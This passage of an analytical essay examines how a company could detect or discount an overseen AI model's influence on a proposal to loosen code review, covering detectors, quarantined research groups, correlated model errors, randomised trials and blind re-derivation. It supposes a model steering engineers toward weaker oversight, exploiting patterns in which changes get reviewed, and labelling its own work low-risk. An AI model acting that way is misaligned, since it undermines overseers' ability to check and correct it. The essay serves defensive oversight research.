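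When a person and a model both contribute to a text, developers must also decide what the detector should look for. Schnell considers writers who accept a model's outline but write every sentence themselves, or who take a model's ideas and put them in their own words. Anyone training a detector needs a rule for labelling such texts "human" or "AI", and the detector's accuracy is measured against that rule. A detector trained to recognise model-written sentences could be 99% accurate and still not show whether the review memo's argument came from the overseen model.

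The same formula shows how hard it is to answer the right question, which is whether the engineer thought of sampling herself or took the idea from the model. These two histories are the two sources in the formula. She wrote the memo alone in both, so the memos would probably be very similar. If the distance between the two sources were 0.1, the best possible detector would be wrong 45% of the time.

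Schnell's own paper was also developed with a model's help. Schnell asked GPT-5.6 Pro whether anyone could ever identify an AI-written essay with certainty, and suggested a link to Alan Turing's imitation game. The model connected the question to the statistical theory that the paper relies on, and wrote parts of early drafts. Schnell then rewrote most sections and corrected errors. As with Andrew Maynard's risk paper, readers know about the model's part only because the author described it.

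### Measuring how much a person contributed

Instead of labelling a text as human or AI, some researchers try to measure how much of it came from a person. One method, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2026, assumes that a person who contributed a lot will have written a prompt that makes the final text easy to predict. It computes

φ = 1 − I(y | x) / I(y),

where y is the text, x is the person's prompt, I(y) is how surprising a language model finds the text, and I(y | x) is how surprising it finds the text after seeing the prompt. If the prompt reduces the surprise from 100 units to 40, the score is 60%. The score was high when people asked a model to polish a full draft and low when they supplied only a subject, and it agreed with 96% of human judgements about which of two texts had more human input.

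In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) tested whether the score measures contribution or only predictability. They had seven models write articles from 300 news headlines, and added a line of eight meaningless codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to the end of each article. They scored the same text with and without those codes in the prompt. Including the codes raised the score for all 2,100 articles, by an average of 32 to 51 percentage points depending on the model. Tests on 600 scientific abstracts gave similar results.

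In another test, the researchers asked the models to work the codes into the articles. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's articles scored 85% human on average when the scoring model was given the full prompt, and 15% when it was given the request without the codes. In a smaller comparison using Llama 3.1, adding eight codes to a headline raised the score by 20 points, and supplying a summary instead of a headline raised it by 17.

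This happens because the score weights each part of a text by how surprising it is, and random codes are very surprising. Suppose an article accounts for 80% of the surprise and scores 40%, while a line of codes accounts for 20% and scores 95%. The overall score is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 51%. In a review memo, ticket numbers and file names could affect the score more than the proposal to sample one change in ten, because the proposal takes only a few ordinary words.

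Excluding codes from the calculation would not solve the deeper problem that Amin and colleagues identify, which is that a prompt does not show who thought of its contents. If the engineer pasted her finished memo into the model and asked it to fix the grammar, the score would attribute nearly everything to her, whether she had thought of sampling or the model had suggested it the day before. If her true share of the idea is 100% in the first case and 0% in the second, any method that uses only that prompt and the final text must be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

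That is a worst case, and such a method could still be fairly accurate on average if most people used models in similar ways. The experiments also covered only news and abstracts, and each model scored its own writing. But the manager's situation is close to the worst case, because she wants to know about a particular memo. Amin and colleagues recommend evidence about how an author produced the text, such as interaction logs and revision histories.

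### What a result would mean for the review memo

The engineer wrote every word of the memo, so a watermark detector would almost certainly find nothing. That result would be useful if the manager suspected her of pasting in the model's text. If the detector catches 95% of memos that a model wrote and almost never flags human ones, a negative result lowers the probability that the model wrote the memo from 50% to about 5%. But it would be almost no evidence about who came up with the idea of sampling, because the detector would find nothing in a memo the engineer wrote herself, whether or not the model had suggested the idea. If the manager already knew that the engineer wrote the memo herself, and thought there was a 50% chance that the idea came from the model, the test should leave that estimate at 50%.

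A manager who didn't know how the engineer had worked could learn a little more from a detector, because people who take ideas from a model may also take some of its wording. Suppose detectors flag 40% of memos whose idea came from a model and 10% of memos whose idea came from the author. If she initially put the chance that the idea came from the model at 50%, a positive result would raise it to 80% and a negative one would lower it to 40%. Here the idea did come from the model, so the negative result would move her further from the truth.

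A positive result would also need an explanation, because it would not show whether the engineer had asked the model to rewrite a clumsy paragraph, translate a passage or summarise the incident records. A summary would matter more to a discounting rule than a smoother paragraph, because it could have affected which evidence the memo includes. The manager would have to find out which passage carried the watermark and ask the engineer how it got there.

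## Research groups that work without the model

Logs, watermarks and authors' memories can help trace an argument after someone has made it. A company can also act beforehand by keeping some of its researchers away from the model while they study a question about the model's oversight. This *quarantined group* uses neither the overseen model nor material derived from it. If the group proposes looser oversight, such as reviewing one change in ten, and the quarantine has held, the proposal did not come from the model.

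Nobody appears to have published a plan for an AI oversight research group that works without the model, although the worry behind the idea is familiar. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that companies using AI agents for safety research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that the agents tend to make the same mistakes, because they share weights, training data and training methods. In one example, an agent writes ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe, but all ten depend on the same assumption, so a reader who counts them as separate findings will be far too confident. The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggest better training, ways to split hard judgements into easier ones, and experiments on how people and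 agents should work together, but they do not suggest a group that works without AI. Anyone designing one has to borrow from other fields, and the closest precedent is in software.

### Clean-room software

In the early 1980s, companies that wanted to sell IBM-compatible computers needed a BIOS (the built-in program that starts a computer) that behaved like IBM's. IBM's code was under copyright, so Phoenix Technologies used a method called a clean room. One team studied IBM's BIOS and wrote a specification of what it did. A second team, which had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new program from the specification. In a typical clean room, a lawyer also checks the specification for copyrighted material before the second team receives it. Independent creation does not infringe copyright, so evidence that the second team never saw the original is a strong defence.

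An American court used this kind of evidence in a 1989 case in which Intel accused the Japanese company NEC of copying its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. NEC's programmer had studied Intel's microcode, so NEC couldn't claim to have used a clean room. For the trial, it hired an outside engineer, gave him specifications but not Intel's code, and had him write his own version. His microcode resembled both Intel's and NEC's in places. The judge concluded that the processor's design had dictated those similarities, and ruled that NEC's product did not infringe. The engineer's work showed what someone would write without seeing the original, much as the counterfactual test is meant to show what people would argue without the model's influence.

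A claim of independent work can fail if the group has seen the original. Atari Games couldn't work out the program that locked unauthorised cartridges out of Nintendo's console, so it obtained the source code from the US Copyright Office under false pretences. In 1992 an appeals court upheld an order against Atari, partly because its program included instructions it did not need, which suggested copying. An arbitrary detail could also reveal that the model's work had leaked to a research group meant to work without it. If the model had recommended reviewing 11% of changes and the group proposed the same figure, someone should check whether the group had seen the model's recommendation.

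The clean-room analogy fails at the specification, which can legally be full of ideas from the original because copyright protects only their expression. A discounting rule, however, applies to the ideas themselves. Suppose one team discussed code review with the model and then told a second team to "specify a system in which people check a random tenth of changes". The second team would receive the kind of idea the quarantine should keep out, so the first team can safely pass on only the question.

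Copyright law can also permit exposure to the original work. In 2000 a court allowed Connectix to copy Sony's PlayStation BIOS repeatedly while developing a competing product, because the copying was fair use and the finished product contained none of Sony's code. The engineer's memo contains none of the model's sentences, but that would not exempt it from a discounting rule. Patents protect inventions rather than wording, but a clean room does not help against a patent claim because independent invention is not a defence. It does matter under a discounting rule, where the group is trying to show that it reached the argument independently.

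### Setting up a quarantined group

Nearly everyone at an AI company has used its models, so eligibility would have to depend on exposure to the question. Someone who had used the model only to fix unrelated bugs could join, but not someone who had discussed code review with it or read the review memo. An organiser could ask candidates about this and check their interaction logs. Those who qualified might often be newcomers, staff back from long leave or outside consultants, who know the code least. More people who know the code well would be eligible if the organiser chose members before anyone proposed looser review.

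The group would stop using the overseen model entirely, including for code completion, search summaries and automatic meeting notes. Members would read the original incident records instead of the model's summaries and decide for themselves which past changes were harmful. They would still have to read the model's code, because they would be judging how to review it, but the organiser could remove the notes attached to each change, where an agent might have described its own work as low-risk.

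Someone outside the group has to write the question, and its wording can expose the group to the model's framing. "Is it safe to review one change in ten?" reveals the proposal, so a better question would be "How should people review the model's code changes?" The engineer should not write the question, because she has already discussed it with the model. A second person could check the question and any documents the group requests later, as the clean-room lawyer does.

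Members would first write down their conclusions and reasons separately, then discuss them and write a joint answer that includes any dissent. All of this would go to a record keeper before anyone in the group saw the memo. Members who later read the memo could not join a second attempt at the same question. The record keeper should not report to the group or to the memo's author. They would keep a dated list of everything that went in or came out, on a system the overseen model cannot edit.

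### Older models and other companies' models

A company might relax the quarantine and let the group use a substitute, either one of the company's older models or another developer's. This would remove the overseen model, but the substitute's answers might not be independent of the overseen model's, because developers train models on much of the same text and in similar ways.

Statisticians can express the loss of independence as a number. If n advisers are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have correlation ρ, averaging their estimates is as useful as averaging those of

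n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent advisers. Two advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.3 independent ones.

Several researchers have measured these correlations. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested models on reasoning problems, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The last column of the table shows the formula applied to these results.

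| Source | Models compared | Error correlation | Independent models that two are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs as a Jury* | One model, asked repeatedly | 0.68 | 1.2 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | Models from one family | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | Models from different families | 0.47 | 1.4 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Google's Gemini models | 0.40 | 1.4 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 1.4 |
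| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | A leading model and one with downloadable weights | 0.07 | 1.9 |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.1 |

Spiro's figure probably overstates the problem, because a forecast's error depends partly on the outcome. By this measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they reasoned in different ways. The other figures still suggest that switching to another company's best model adds little independence.

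Models' accuracy may predict shared mistakes better than their developer does. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Pairs from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, sharing a company made slightly more difference than accuracy did. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

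An older, weaker model might therefore err more independently than a rival's newest one, though it would also err more often. But an older model from the same developer might have helped to train the overseen model, as Claude models do when they rank responses for their successors. The two could then share a leaning that a test of factual errors would miss.

A company would do better to measure how independent a substitute model is than to infer this from its brand. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a small study with six combinations of models, found that a large Qwen model's errors were more like a Gemma model's than a smaller Qwen model's. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models made highly correlated forecasts, but that Grok 4's were less like the rest.

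Consulting many substitute models does not necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

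Writing a proposal for code review is an open-ended task, and researchers disagree about how similar different models' answers are on such tasks. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models' answers were 71% to 82% similar on average. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same question look somewhat alike. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% passed the earlier paper's main threshold for similarity. The earlier paper's own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some similarity remained beyond that baseline, but there was no comparison with human answers. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) made that comparison a month later, using 23 models and about three people per question, and found that different model families gave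 more similar answers than people did.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. If models suggest random sampling equally often for a review backlog, a substitute model would probably suggest it too, and the manager would learn little from its agreement with the overseen model.

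Models may also share a bias in favour of AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised models' salary estimates by about 10%. Nobody has shown that this bias extends to judgements about oversight. If it does, replacing the overseen model with another company's would not remove it.

A group that uses no AI avoids these problems, but its members may still make the same mistakes as the model. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases across five subject areas already resembled the models' before ChatGPT's release (r = 0.87), which suggests that models learned these biases from people. Five subject areas are too few to establish this. If they did, the group might agree with the model because both had repeated a common human error. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that looser review was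 safe, even though the model had not influenced the group.

### Measuring the model's influence by random assignment

Even when nobody can trace a particular argument, a company can estimate how much the overseen model changes a group's conclusions by randomly assigning access to it, much as the Anthropic trial randomly assigned its agent's preferences. Half the participants would consult the model and half would work in quarantine, all with the same question and records. The difference between the two halves in how many people recommend looser review would be an estimate of the model's influence.

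Comparing conclusions before and after people gain access to a model is less reliable. Spiro made this comparison using human forecasts on 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but mostly because both were moving towards the truth. After adjusting for that, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it could easily have missed a real influence.

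A randomised trial can have the same weakness if it is small. The number of people needed in each half, or arm, is approximately

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the share who recommend looser review without the model, p₂ is the share who do so with it, and p̄ is the average of the two. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

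If the model raises support for looser review from 50% to 70%, the company needs about 93 people per arm, or 186 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Many safety teams are smaller than that. With 20 people per arm, the trial would have about a one in four chance of detecting the same rise. For an 80% chance with that many people, the model would have to raise support from 50% to 90%.

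The formula also assumes that people reach their conclusions separately. If they worked in groups of five, and answers within a group had a correlation of 0.3, the company would need 2.2 times as many people (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 205 per arm. This is another reason to collect individual answers before any discussion. A small team could learn more by repeating the trial on several questions, or by asking what share of changes people should review instead of asking a yes-or-no question.

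A large enough trial would also give the manager upper and lower bounds on the probability that one memo's recommendation depended on the model. Suppose it finds that 70% of people recommend looser review with the model and 50% without it, and that the engineer resembles the participants. The people whose recommendation depends on the model are those who would recommend looser review only with it. They must make up at least 20% of everyone, because support rises by that much, and at most 50%, because the other half would recommend looser review even without the model. The engineer is among the 70% who recommend looser review after using the model, so the probability that her recommendation depended on it is between 20/70 and 50/70, or 29% and 71%.

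Adding more participants would not narrow that range. The manager could settle on 29% only by assuming that the model never talks anyone out of looser review. The trial also would not show whether the people the model persuaded were wrong, because it might have given them good reasons.

### How exposure leaks in

Keeping people away from the model is easier than keeping them away from everyone who uses it. A manager who had discussed the backlog with the model might pass on its argument by complaining to the group that reviewers waste time on harmless changes. Nobody seems to have measured how often a model's ideas spread this way inside a company, but even a small weekly risk adds up. If each of eight members had an independent 5% chance per week of hearing the model's argument, the chance that none of them had heard it after four weeks would be about 19% (0.95³²). For a group that finished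 in one week, it would be about 66%.

The organiser could ask members what they had heard, but only after they had submitted their answers, because asking "Has anyone mentioned random sampling?" would itself expose them to the idea.

Leaks also make the model's influence harder to measure. If a fifth of the people in the quarantined arm heard the argument and responded as though they had used the model, support in that arm would rise from 50% to 54%. The difference between the arms would shrink from 20 points to 16, so the trial would need about 144 people per arm instead of 93.

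Models could also influence such a group through published text. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of how similarly 105 language models answer questions, discloses that three Claude models, which were also among its subjects, helped to run the study, build the analysis and edit the text, though the author takes credit for the questions, methods and argument. A quarantined group at Anthropic that read the paper when choosing a substitute model would be reading text that Claude had edited. The group could read only work published before the overseen model existed, but it would then miss all research on that model, and earlier models may have helped to write some of the older work.

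### The cost of working without AI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives some idea of what a research group would lose by working without the model. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, notes that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. It also reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer together with a 2024 model, so access to a much older model may not make up for losing the current one.

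OpenAI's researchers also said they would trade 40% of their headcount, or 30% of their computing power, to keep their agents for three months. Taken literally, the 40% figure means that 100 people without agents get about as much done as 60 people with them. If six people worked without AI for two weeks (60 person-days), the company would lose about 24 person-days of work. It could accept that loss for an occasional important decision about oversight, but probably not for all its safety research.

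A group working without the model might lose less on a question about code review than on programming. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some researchers working on pretraining, the first main stage of training, had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. All of these accounts depend on the researchers remembering where ideas came from, and participants in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment often claimed a chatbot's ideas as their own. The models may have contributed more than the researchers remembered. If so, a group working without a model would lose some good ideas as well as time.

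## Having people derive the argument again

A company that already has the review memo can ask people to test the memo's argument, and can choose how much of it to show them. They could read the memo and check each line, or start from premises that everyone accepts and work out what follows. They could also answer the memo's question without seeing the memo, which is called *blind re-derivation*.

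Checking a memo line by line catches false figures and bad inferences, but not omissions, which can make the memo misleading even if every statement in it is true. It also doesn't show where the argument came from, since a sound step looks the same whoever thought of it.

To rebuild the argument, the company would write down premises that both the engineer and a sceptic accept, such as the number of harmful changes reviewers found last year, and ask other people what follows from them. If those people can't get to "review one in ten" without adding a premise, they have found a hidden assumption, perhaps that the model will behave the same way when fewer people are reading its work. This tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but not whether the premises are true or who chose them. If the model chose them during its afternoon conversation with the engineer, it still influenced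 the rebuilt argument, even if nobody used it in the rebuilding.

In a blind re-derivation, a quarantined group gets only the question of how people should review the model's code changes. If the group also recommends sampling, the manager can rely on its case, which did not come from the model, instead of the memo. She then no longer needs to find out whether the engineer took the idea from the model. The result also suggests that the engineer could have thought of sampling unaided, though not that she would have.

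### What reading the memo first does to a group's verdict

An example with invented figures shows why the group should not read the memo first. Suppose a group that has not read the model's case endorses looser review with probability 0.7 if it is safe and 0.2 if it is not. Its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and raises the manager's estimate that looser review is safe from 30% to 60%. Now suppose a group that has read the case endorses looser review with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.8 if it is not. The ratio is then about 1.1, and her estimate rises only to 33%. She would need endorsements from about eleven groups that had read the case to match one from a group that had not, even if the eleven groups' errors were independent, which is unlikely when they have all read the same case.

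Exposure matters less when a group rejects the proposal. The exposed group rejects a safe proposal 10% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, so its rejection halves the odds that the proposal is safe and lowers her estimate to 18%. A rejection by the unexposed group would lower it to a similar level, 14%. With these figures, a company could use people who have read the memo to find reasons against it, but would need people who haven't read it to get much support for it.

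Experiments on AI advice give clearer evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size. Analysts in the Anthropic trial usually followed the agent, but every option was defensible, so the trial could not show whether they would have followed bad advice as readily. In the experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, the AI promoted inferior options and shifted preferences towards them by up to 38 percentage points. If reading the model's case raised endorsement of an unsafe proposal by 38 points instead of the 60 assumed above, the exposed group would endorse it 58% of the time. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.6, and the manager's estimate would rise to 40%. The earlier ratio of 1.1 may therefore be too pessimistic, though a shift in preference is only roughly comparable to a change in endorsement.

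Choosing more experienced readers may not help, since the asking prices in the property experiment swayed estate agents as much as students. Rushing probably makes the problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI agents can produce research faster than people can comfortably review it, and cite a 2012 review of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice.

### Proofs that people can accept from anyone

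Some arguments don't need to be derived again. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Mathematicians have efficient ways to compute the determinant of a large table. The new proofs establish that there is no comparably efficient way to compute the permanent using additions and multiplications. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic's paper names an internal Claude model as its author, but readers don't need to discount the proof for that reason.

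Both companies also published their proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that Lean needs every step, including the obvious ones that people usually skip. A small part of the software, called the kernel, then checks that each step follows from basic axioms. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP passed three independently written checkers. The method also works for proofs that nobody could read in full, such as the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about 17 million lines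 of Lean.

Skill at making false claims convincing does little to help an advocate get them past a proof checker. If a model could prove a true theorem only one time in a hundred, but could get a false one past the checker only one time in a million, a successful check would favor the theorem being true by a likelihood ratio of 10,000, whatever the model's motives. Leaving out a thousand failed attempts also doesn't weaken a proof, though an engineer's case is weaker if she leaves out two weeks of bad results.

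People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. NDTV notes that Lean verifies the statements in the formal files, not whether they match the paper's wording. But the definitions and the theorem are usually much shorter than the proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes learning that an OpenAI writeup had solved a problem Yuen had left open in 2016. Yuen had not yet had time to study the proof but presumed it was correct, and mentioned a reported Lean version.

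### The premises of the review memo

The arithmetic, which anyone can check, is the only part of the review memo that resembles a mathematical proof. The 65% chance of catching at least one of ten harmful changes holds only if reviewers recognise every harmful change they read. The company could test this by planting known faults. If reviewers spot only 70% of them, the chance falls to 52%. The test result would be fairly independent of the model if people chose the faults without its help.

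The memo also assumes that the model can't predict which changes people will read. Engineers can make this assumption more likely to hold by drawing the sample after the model has submitted its work, using a random number generator it can't access. They can inspect that arrangement, but it is harder to rule out every clue the model could use, such as a pattern of nobody reviewing anything late on a Friday.

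The forecast of whether the model would make ten harmful changes or only one depends partly on which past changes someone counted as harmful. An unexposed group working from the original incident records might count differently, so blind re-derivation would help most with this forecast.

Finally, someone has to decide whether the time saved is worth the risk. Suppose the model makes 1,000 changes a month and each takes 20 minutes to review. Reviewing only a 10% sample would save 300 hours. If two of the changes are harmful and full review would catch both, sampling would let an average of 1.8 through, or one for every 167 hours saved. Two groups could accept these figures and still disagree about whether to sample, because one cares more about the backlog and the other about the damage. If a quarantined group agreed with the memo on this, that would show that people can hold the same priorities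 without the model's influence, but not that those priorities are right.

### How well people judge such arguments

In his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith, who later wrote parts of Claude's constitution, compared research fields by how people evaluate work in them. In some fields, they can check whether a number improves. In empirical sciences, they must interpret results, but experiments and formal methods help, and these fields have a fairly good record. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, they can only think and argue, and their disagreements tend to persist. Carlsmith considers a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough to use, at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into a judgement of risk. The memo's forecast requires a similar judgement.

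*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often AI safety researchers agree about which research proposals are better. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher from the other pair 53% of the time, little better than chance. Discussion alone did not improve this, but agreement was 68% among revised judgements that the researchers held with strong confidence.

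The team then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. The team estimated that other researchers would agree with the expert labels on these pairs 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures are for clear cases, selected from a much larger set on which researchers often disagreed.

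Agreement is not accuracy, but a simple model connects the two. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two judges are each right with probability q and make independent errors, they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

Agreement of 77% then implies that each judge is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% implies about 62%. The invented unexposed group was right 70% of the time about a safe proposal and 80% of the time about an unsafe one, both between those figures. If the group were right only 62% of the time in both cases, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.6 instead of 3.5. Judges who shared a bias could agree this often but be right less often. Choosing between research proposals is also a different task from deciding how to review code, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much a re-derivation is worth.

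The judges also spent only 90 minutes on each batch of 15 proposals in the first round, or six minutes per proposal, and a commenter on a forum post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. More time might have reduced the misreadings that caused 17% of the disagreements. It would probably have helped less with the 23% caused by different expectations, for instance about how future AI systems will behave, or the 21% caused by weighing qualities such as importance and novelty differently. The memo's conclusion depends on judgements like these. Replacing the human judges with models would not have helped, because the best model Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched only 60% of the expert labels.

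Bowkis and colleagues argue that reviewers may find it especially hard to spot errors in AI-written safety research. They are most worried about tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training a model to win reviewers' approval on such tasks removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose that before this training, a model's report would contain ten errors and reviewers would catch eight. Training might remove those eight, and reviewers would then find nothing wrong with a report that still contained two. People also seek approval for their work, but Bowkis and colleagues think this pressure is stronger for AI.

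A model can also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent builds a test for scheming, meaning the pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A person probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

In most sciences, later experiments correct bad judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, an idea physicists abandoned after new experiments and the theory of relativity. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in AI safety the correction might come only after a dangerous system has been released. The review memo has a smaller version of this problem. If its argument is wrong, the company will be reading only a tenth of the changes that could reveal the mistake.

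### Judging the process as well as the result

People can evaluate a piece of work by examining it directly or, when they can't do that well, by looking at how it was produced. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation. Someone deciding whether to trust a string theory textbook could check the physics or find out who wrote it and how, and most people would do some of both. Carlsmith says researchers often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, but may find such evidence harder to get for an AI, so they may need to examine the AI's output more closely than a colleague's.

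A discounting rule is a simple process-focused evaluation. Carlsmith would like better evidence about the process, including experiments on how models behave when people can't easily check their work and research into what happens inside them. If a company had strong evidence of this kind that its model gave candid advice about its own oversight, the company could reduce the discount.

Blind re-derivation uses people instead of the model, and the manager understands people's motives and habits better. That is a reason to use it even if people are only moderately accurate. But they may also have an interest in the result. Group members who normally spend their mornings reviewing code might be glad to conclude that they can stop.

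### When people cannot reproduce the argument

One objection to blind re-derivation is that a group may fail because the model found something people would not have. Mathematicians spent 47 years looking for a proof that VP ≠ VNP without success, and models then found correct ones. People's failure to find a proof would have been a bad reason to reject the models' proofs.

A failure should count for more when the group was likely to succeed if the argument was right. With the earlier figures of 70% and 20%, a failure lowers the manager's estimate from 30% to 14%. But if the group would find the argument only 5% of the time when its conclusion was true, and 1% of the time when it was false, a failure lowers her estimate only to 29%.

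The company also has to decide what counts as the same argument. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), an AI judge compared pairs of research ideas and found that fewer than one pair in a thousand matched on the whole idea. If re-derivation required a complete match, nearly every attempt would fail, whether or not the model had found anything unusual. Requiring the same conclusion and at least one of the same main reasons would be more sensible.

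Even then, people may disagree about what matches. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes an astronomy pilot in which people and models labelled research questions. Two human raters gave the same label only 41–44% of the time. The paper recommends using fewer labels and defining them by conditions raters can check. A company could likewise write checkable criteria for a match before anyone sees the group's answer.

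If the group can't derive the argument again, that is also a reason to look further. Suppose the model had argued that people who read every change get tired and miss most faults, and the group had not thought of this. The manager could give the group the reviewers' hours and error records, without the argument, and see whether it drew the same conclusion. She could also plant faults and test how many are caught when reviewers read every change and when they read a random tenth. If reviewers caught 30% of the faults in the changes they read under full review and 90% under sampling, full review would find 30 of every 100 faults and sampling would find 9. Full review would find more faults even though the model was right about fatigue.

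Some arguments may be impossible to test this way. Bowkis and colleagues expect that future models may rely on concepts that people can't follow. If an argument for looser oversight relied on such concepts, accepting it would mean trusting the model about its own supervision. The manager could keep full review without concluding that the argument was false, but if it was right, the company would keep paying for unnecessary reviews. That cost could grow as models improve, because people would fail to reproduce more of their correct arguments. Failing to reproduce an argument would then be weaker evidence against it, but it would still count in the argument's favor if a group that hadn't been exposed to it reproduced it.

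## Setting aside an argument once its source is known

Suppose the manager has already read the memo and found it convincing when the company finds a logged conversation in which the model suggested sampling to the engineer. Under a discounting rule, she must now give the memo less weight. In the earlier invented example, the memo raised her estimate of the probability that looser review was safe by 33 percentage points if an ordinary author wrote it, but by only 3 if a skilled advocate did. If she treats the model as a skilled advocate, she has to undo about nine-tenths of the memo's effect on her.

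Nobody appears to have tested whether people can set aside an argument about AI oversight once they know its source. Psychologists have studied similar tasks, and courts have had to decide what to do when people may be unable to perform them.

### Labels on AI-written messages

The mildest approach is to tell readers that an AI wrote the text and leave them to adjust for that. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Participants rated their support for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, from 0 to 100. They then read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of the policy and rated their support again. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy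 expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points, and the labels made little difference. The AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and by −1.04 points compared with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result. Even taking the largest reduction within each interval, the AI label would have removed only about 18% of the message's effect compared with no label and about 30% compared with the human label, whereas the manager has to remove about 90%.

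However, she has a better reason to adjust than the participants did. They had no grounds to think GPT-4o had a stake in student athletes' pay, the label called it an expert, and nobody asked them to discount what it wrote. They may have decided that the arguments were equally good whoever wrote them. Among participants who saw no label, 31% assumed an AI was the author, which would have made any effect of the AI label harder to detect. The experiment shows that people don't always discount an argument just because it is labeled as an AI's, but it doesn't show that they fail to do so when they have a reason.

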